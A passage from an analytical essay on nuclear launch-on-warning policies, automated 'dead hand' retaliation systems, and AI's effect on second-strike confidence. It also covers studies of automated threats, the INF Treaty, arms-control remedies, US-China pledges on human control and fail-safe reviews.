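The doctrine's list of dangers that nuclear deterrence should counter includes missile defences, intermediate-range missiles, precise conventional weapons, hypersonic weapons and drones, but not AI. The new trigger has not led to a nuclear response, although Ukraine has sent large groups of drones across the border many times. The provision on attacks against critical sites dates back to at least 2001, when *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* recorded that Russian doctrine envisaged a first strike if an enemy attacked key parts of the warning or command system.

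Satellites are the weak part of Russia's warning system. The last Soviet-designed warning satellites stopped working in 2014, and Russia had none until it launched the first of a new type in November 2015. It had launched six by the end of 2022. Russia does not publish their condition, so outsiders infer it from small changes in their orbits. If the satellites failed, Russia would have to depend on radar, which in the Soviet timetable gave 14 minutes' warning of an American intercontinental missile, compared with 30 from satellites.

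Part of Russia's warning process was already automatic in 2001. Officers at two command posts normally had to confirm a satellite alarm, but if the number of detections passed a certain minimum, the system might send the signal straight to the highest level without waiting for them. The system also would not pass on a launch order without a "missile attack" signal, so for a first strike officers would have to create that signal by hand, on the orders of both the president and the defence minister. This requirement was meant to stop a president from starting a nuclear war alone, though Russia may have changed it since.

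Perimeter apparently still exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on duty. Viktor Yesin, the former missile officer who recalled the alert during Able Archer, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it, but he doubted that enough missiles would survive an attack for Perimeter to launch. He said Russia would have to consider striking first if the United States again put intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Yesin had faced Pershing II, which raised the same fear, and his remarks suggest that a guaranteed launch order does not reassure a state that expects to lose its weapons. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, reminded President Trump of the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel. Trump responded by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines.

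### The United States

The United States keeps the option to launch under attack but says it does not rely on it. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, said that American forces could withstand an initial attack and still retaliate. The Reagan administration took much the same position. The United States keeps the option because it has about 400 intercontinental missiles in silos whose positions every opponent knows. A president would not have to launch them before they were destroyed, because the submarines at sea could still retaliate.

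No American document has named AI as a reason to launch sooner, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. It is less clear whether the president has delegated launch authority to others. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan allowed commanders to launch in some circumstances, but any such arrangements today are secret.

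### India, Pakistan and North Korea

Launch on warning is barely practical for India and Pakistan. They are so close together that missiles would arrive within minutes, and neither has a warning network like the American or Russian one.

India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, with some exceptions for chemical and biological attacks. Only a council led by the prime minister may order a launch, but in 2003 the government said it had approved "alternate chains of command" for retaliation. Pakistan makes no promise against first use. It says its leadership keeps central control even over short-range nuclear missiles, though outside analysts wonder whether it would delegate launch authority in a war. Pakistan's clearest reason for worry is India's precise conventional weapons. In May 2025 Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages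 the country's nuclear arsenal.

North Korea comes closest to announcing automatic retaliation. Under a law of September 2022, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system for the country's nuclear forces. The law does not mention AI or any machine, and a standing order to a few trusted officers would satisfy it. It is a fairly direct response to South Korea's stated plan to attack the North's leaders with conventional missiles if war begins.

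### An American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States build its own version. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were leaving a president too little time to respond, and that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to keep its deterrent. Their aim was to give Moscow or Beijing less reason to attempt a decapitation strike. They repeated the case in a later article.

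There are other ways to get that advantage. A president can delegate authority to a commander in a bunker or an aircraft, who can question a strange report. Missile submarines do not have to fire within minutes, so the United States mainly needs someone alive to give the order and a working radio link. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that the United States does not need an automated chain of command but Russia does. That makes sense, since Russia has fewer submarines at sea and more reason to fear for its command.

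Even people who want more AI in nuclear operations mostly reject automatic launch. In 2021 Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, but they wrote, "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making." In January 2024 Michael Depp and Paul Scharre pointed out in War on the Rocks that AI often lacks the understanding of context that Stanislav Petrov used to dismiss the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

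An automatic retaliation system would also be a more tempting target for hackers, because a forged input could start a war as well as prevent a reply. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officials, officers and academics, many players who could hack the enemy's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

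The danger of such a system would depend heavily on its trigger. A system that fires on a missile warning turns every convincing false alarm into a war. One that waits for both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership is safer, because two separate faults have to occur at once to set it off by mistake. Suppose the explosion sensors give a false reading in one hour out of 100,000, and contact with the leadership fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the two faults are independent, they coincide in one hour out of a billion, or about once in 114,000 years.

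But an earthquake could cause both a false reading and a loss of contact. If one false reading in ten also came with a loss of contact, the two would coincide about once in a million hours, which is nearly a 1 per cent chance each year. Switching the system on only for a two-week crisis would cut the risk to about one in 3,000. In a conventional war, though, bombing might cut the communications and shake the sensors every day.

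### Using a machine to make threats

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry that a state could use automated launch more aggressively, to make its nuclear threats believable. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear war if NATO intervenes. NATO might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would invite Russia's own destruction. If Russia has handed the decision to a computer, NATO can no longer rely on that reasoning, because the computer would launch even if Russia would be destroyed as a result. The idea comes from Schelling's game of chicken, in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the car so that the other driver has to swerve.

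*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three experiments, all using a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, he keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

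In the two studies of the public, each person read one of these versions. In the third study, British MPs read both, in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 British adults, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | over 13 points higher |
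| About 1,060 British adults, February 2024 | higher | no significant difference | higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | no significant difference; about 39% in both versions | about 9 points lower | no significant difference |

Participants in the first study read an explicit statement that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The other two studies omitted this statement, which made the contrast less stark and the test harder.

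The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they did not think it was any more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of that estimate when a computer was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Nine points is only about ten MPs, so another sample could easily give a different result. An earlier version of the paper also compared both threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Making the nuclear threat explicit changed the MPs' support for military action about twice as much as automating it did.

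The experiments also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in a real crisis, because all participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In reality, nobody outside Russia can easily check what a program will do. Putin would have a strong reason to announce an automatic system and secretly keep a way to stop it, since a false alarm could otherwise destroy his own country. If NATO suspected that, it would again have to guess whether Putin himself would fire.

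## What could restore confidence in a second strike?

The Soviet Union got rid of Pershing II by treaty. Under the INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The ban covered nuclear and conventional missiles, but not those fired from ships, submarines or aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

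By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. The United States destroyed its last Pershing II on 6 May 1991, and the Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 six days later, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Each side first declared how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors then visited the bases to check the figures, watched crews destroy the missiles, and returned to confirm that the bases no longer used them. They could also visit declared sites at short notice. At Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, up to 30 inspectors lived outside the gates of plants that had made the missiles and checked vehicles as they left.

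### Why did Moscow accept?

Reagan had proposed scrapping these missiles in 1981, and Moscow had refused. One explanation for Moscow's change of position is that the deployment worked, because Pershing II gave the Soviet Union something it badly wanted removed. Andrian Danilevich remembered the General Staff having second thoughts about the SS-20. Another explanation credits Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, disliked nuclear weapons and wanted to spend less on arms.

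Many historians think Washington changed too, with Reagan turning to engagement after the war scare and under pressure from antinuclear campaigners. *Negotiating Primacy*, a study of the 1980s arms talks, argues instead that his administration competed as hard as before and used the language of stability to do so, though its evidence comes mainly from the separate talks on long-range weapons.

The dates suggest that both the missiles and Gorbachev mattered. All 108 Pershing II launchers were in place by the end of 1985, yet at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 Gorbachev refused a deal on these missiles unless Reagan also accepted limits on missile defence. On 28 February 1987 Moscow dropped that condition, and by July it had agreed in principle to on-site inspection, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The military threat had hardly changed between October and February, so Gorbachev's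 own judgement probably decided the timing. But without missiles in Germany, he would have had much less to gain from a treaty.

### Why the treaty ended

The United States raised concerns about Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty in 2013 and made them public a year later, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, which Russia denied. When the United States withdrew in August 2019, Secretary of State Michael Pompeo said it would not stay in a treaty "that is deliberately violated by Russia". The Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today* (2019) objected that withdrawing gave up the legal and political pressure on Russia to comply.

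The right to inspect had expired in 2001, so neither side could send inspectors during the treaty's last 18 years. Inspectors might have missed the Russian missile anyway, because they could visit only declared sites. Without inspections, the dispute depended on secret intelligence that Washington was reluctant to publish.

### What can governments still count?

Software is much harder to inspect than missile launchers, which an inspector can count and watch being cut up. A government that deletes a program for recognising mobile launchers may have kept a copy on a small drive. The same program may also have conventional military uses, such as counting tanks. An inspector who studied the program closely enough to know what it could find would also learn how to hide launchers from it, so its owner would have good reason to refuse the inspection.

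The INF Treaty had a similar gap. Its elimination protocol, in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), allowed each side to remove the guidance equipment and the nuclear device from a missile before destroying it. The Americans therefore kept all their knowledge of radar guidance. The treaty still removed the threat, because the guidance was harmless without a missile. AI that can recognise a launcher or a command post likewise needs sensors for data and a weapon that can arrive in time, and governments can limit some of these sensors and weapons.

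**Missiles near capitals** are the easiest to limit, because satellites and inspectors can watch known bases. But moving them farther away adds little flight time. By the rough formula used for Pershing II, a missile would take about 11 minutes to reach Moscow from Pershing II's bases in Germany and 13 minutes from 3,000 km away, which is farther from Moscow than any part of Britain. The limit would help much more if it put Moscow out of range, but Dark Eagle may have a range of 3,500 km. Russia would also have to remove Oreshnik from Belarus to give London and Paris the same protection.

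Missile submarines could still come closer to their targets than any of these launchers. To check that an opponent's submarines were staying away from its coast, a country would have to be able to find them, and submarines that can be found would no longer provide a safe second strike.

**Vessels that track submarines** pose a slightly easier problem. Two countries could agree to keep attack submarines and underwater drones out of each other's bastions. Each would then check for intruders in its own defended waters, though it could still miss a quiet one. The US Navy would also have to give up hunting Russian or Chinese attack submarines in their bastions during a conventional war, which it would be very reluctant to do.

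**Interceptors in orbit** could be limited to a few hundred. Stopping even ten missiles could take thousands of armed satellites, so Russia and China would still be able to retaliate even if the United States cheated a little. Satellites are visible from the ground, though telling an armed one from an unarmed one might require inspection before launch. Washington is unlikely to agree, because the limit would also make the space-based part of Golden Dome useless against North Korea.

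**Attacks on warning satellites** are a better subject for a promise, because the United States, Russia and China all have such satellites, and a government that suddenly loses them may assume that a first strike is coming. The promise would have to be worded so that it doesn't cover the radar satellites an attacker needs to follow mobile launchers. Otherwise the defender would give up the option of shooting them down.

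### When one side's remedy alarms the other

A government can also make its own forces safer without waiting for an agreement. In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin favoured weapons "relatively better for retaliation than for achieving surprise", though few weapons are good for only one of these purposes.

| Remedy | Benefit to the state that adopts it | What may worry its rival |
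|---|---|---|
| More mobile launchers | more missiles survive | the same missiles could strike first |
| Sending launchers out in a crisis | they leave known bases | it looks like preparation to fire |
| Decoys and tunnels | the attacker wastes warheads | they hide how many missiles there are |
| Spare command posts and radio links | the order to retaliate gets through | they would also help in a long nuclear war |
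| National missile defence | fewer warheads land | it could stop the survivors of a first strike |
| Waiting for explosions before launching | no launch on a false alarm | very little |

How alarming a new missile looks depends partly on how many warheads it carries. An attacker that uses two warheads against each silo can destroy only one warhead if the missile inside carries one, but ten if it carries ten. A ten-warhead missile in a silo is therefore both a powerful first-strike weapon and a tempting target, which gives its owner an extra reason to fire it early.

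The American MX was a missile of this kind. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, nevertheless called it "conducive to stability", according to *Negotiating Primacy*. He argued that it would make Moscow spend money protecting its silos instead of building more dangerous weapons, and that the United States would base the MX where it could survive an attack. But a Soviet planner would have noticed mainly that the MX could destroy his silos.

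The same percentage cut in land-based warheads can shrink one side's arsenal much more than the other's. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles, compared with 24 per cent for the United States. Halving the land-based warheads on both sides would have removed about 38 per cent of the Soviet total and 12 per cent of the American total. American negotiators said that large Soviet land-based missiles were the main danger to stability. Soviet negotiators wanted limits on accurate American weapons and on missile defence. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, the START I treaty of 1991 followed the American view much more closely.

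Decoys and better communications are probably the best remedies to start with, since neither can destroy an enemy missile. A leader who knows that an order to retaliate will get through even after the capital is destroyed has less reason to give it in the first few minutes. This works only if enough weapons survive to carry it out, so a country with few missiles would also need to hide them better or build more.

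### What have governments promised?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues that it still helped by easing worries that the major nuclear powers would automate a launch.

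After the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments spoke of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and found that the governments meant different things by the phrase. The White House emphasised practical deals, while Beijing presented strategic stability as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

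In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet again in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

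A channel like this could be useful if, say, one country found an intruder in its command network and wanted to ask about it before acting. It might not believe the answer, though. Berkowitz (2026) also pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify.

The November 2026 promise about human control is less firmly established. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one side's spoken account. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

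As a modest next step, Chatham House suggests that one government could share its analysis of a rival's military system, such as an AI system, and explain why it finds the system threatening. The rival could then correct any mistakes. This would suit cases where a government overrates its rival's technology, but a rival whose software really could find launchers would be unlikely to admit it.

The United Nations has had less success with the nuclear powers. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, by 118 votes to 9. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, notes that all the nuclear weapons states opposed it or abstained. More governments supported another non-binding resolution, on military AI in general. It passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, compared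 with 115 to 8 for the nuclear one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews of its own systems. These are comprehensive, independent and regular checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In the organisation's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems mostly behave as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately.

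Williams also wants reviewers to look well beyond the launch order, because AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations. A review limited to command and control would have missed the false report about the Chinese ship, because the mistake began with an analyst and a chatbot. Reviewers could require a label on any intelligence report that relies on AI, or test new warning software on the garbled messages of June 1980.

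A state can carry out these reviews without trusting anyone, which makes them more practical than most treaties. But they deal with accidents and misuse, and cannot make a missile harder to find. Because the findings would list its weak points, the state would keep them secret, and its rivals would learn little more than that a review had taken place.

### What good is a human with four minutes?

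A leader who has four minutes to decide and sees only a computer's conclusion may do little more than approve it. Williams makes a similar objection to relying on human control. She writes that it is unclear what such control means if AI has left so little time to decide that people must depend on it to keep up.

The record of false alarms supports her, since in both 1979 and 1983 officers needed more than four minutes to be sure an alarm was false. People also make serious mistakes when they have more time. Agahi warns against using AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, and cites the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people.

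One reply is that even a hurried human is better than none. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet alarm of 1983 on a hunch that no one had programmed into a computer. A person who has no time to prove that an alarm is false can still refuse to fire. But this helps only if no missile launches unless someone orders it, and if the leader believes the country could still retaliate later should the alarm prove real.

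A better reply is to remove the need to decide within four minutes. Besides promising that a human will decide, a government could plan not to launch until nuclear explosions have confirmed an attack. Its rivals could not verify the plan, but it would still prevent a launch on a false alarm from a satellite. The United States could adopt it now, because its submarines can retaliate hours after an attack. China could move towards it by putting more missiles on submarines and trucks, though Washington might see those as a threat too. North Korea would find it hardest, because it has few missiles and no dependable submarine force. Its threat to retaliate "automatically and immediately" is meant to make up for these weaknesses.
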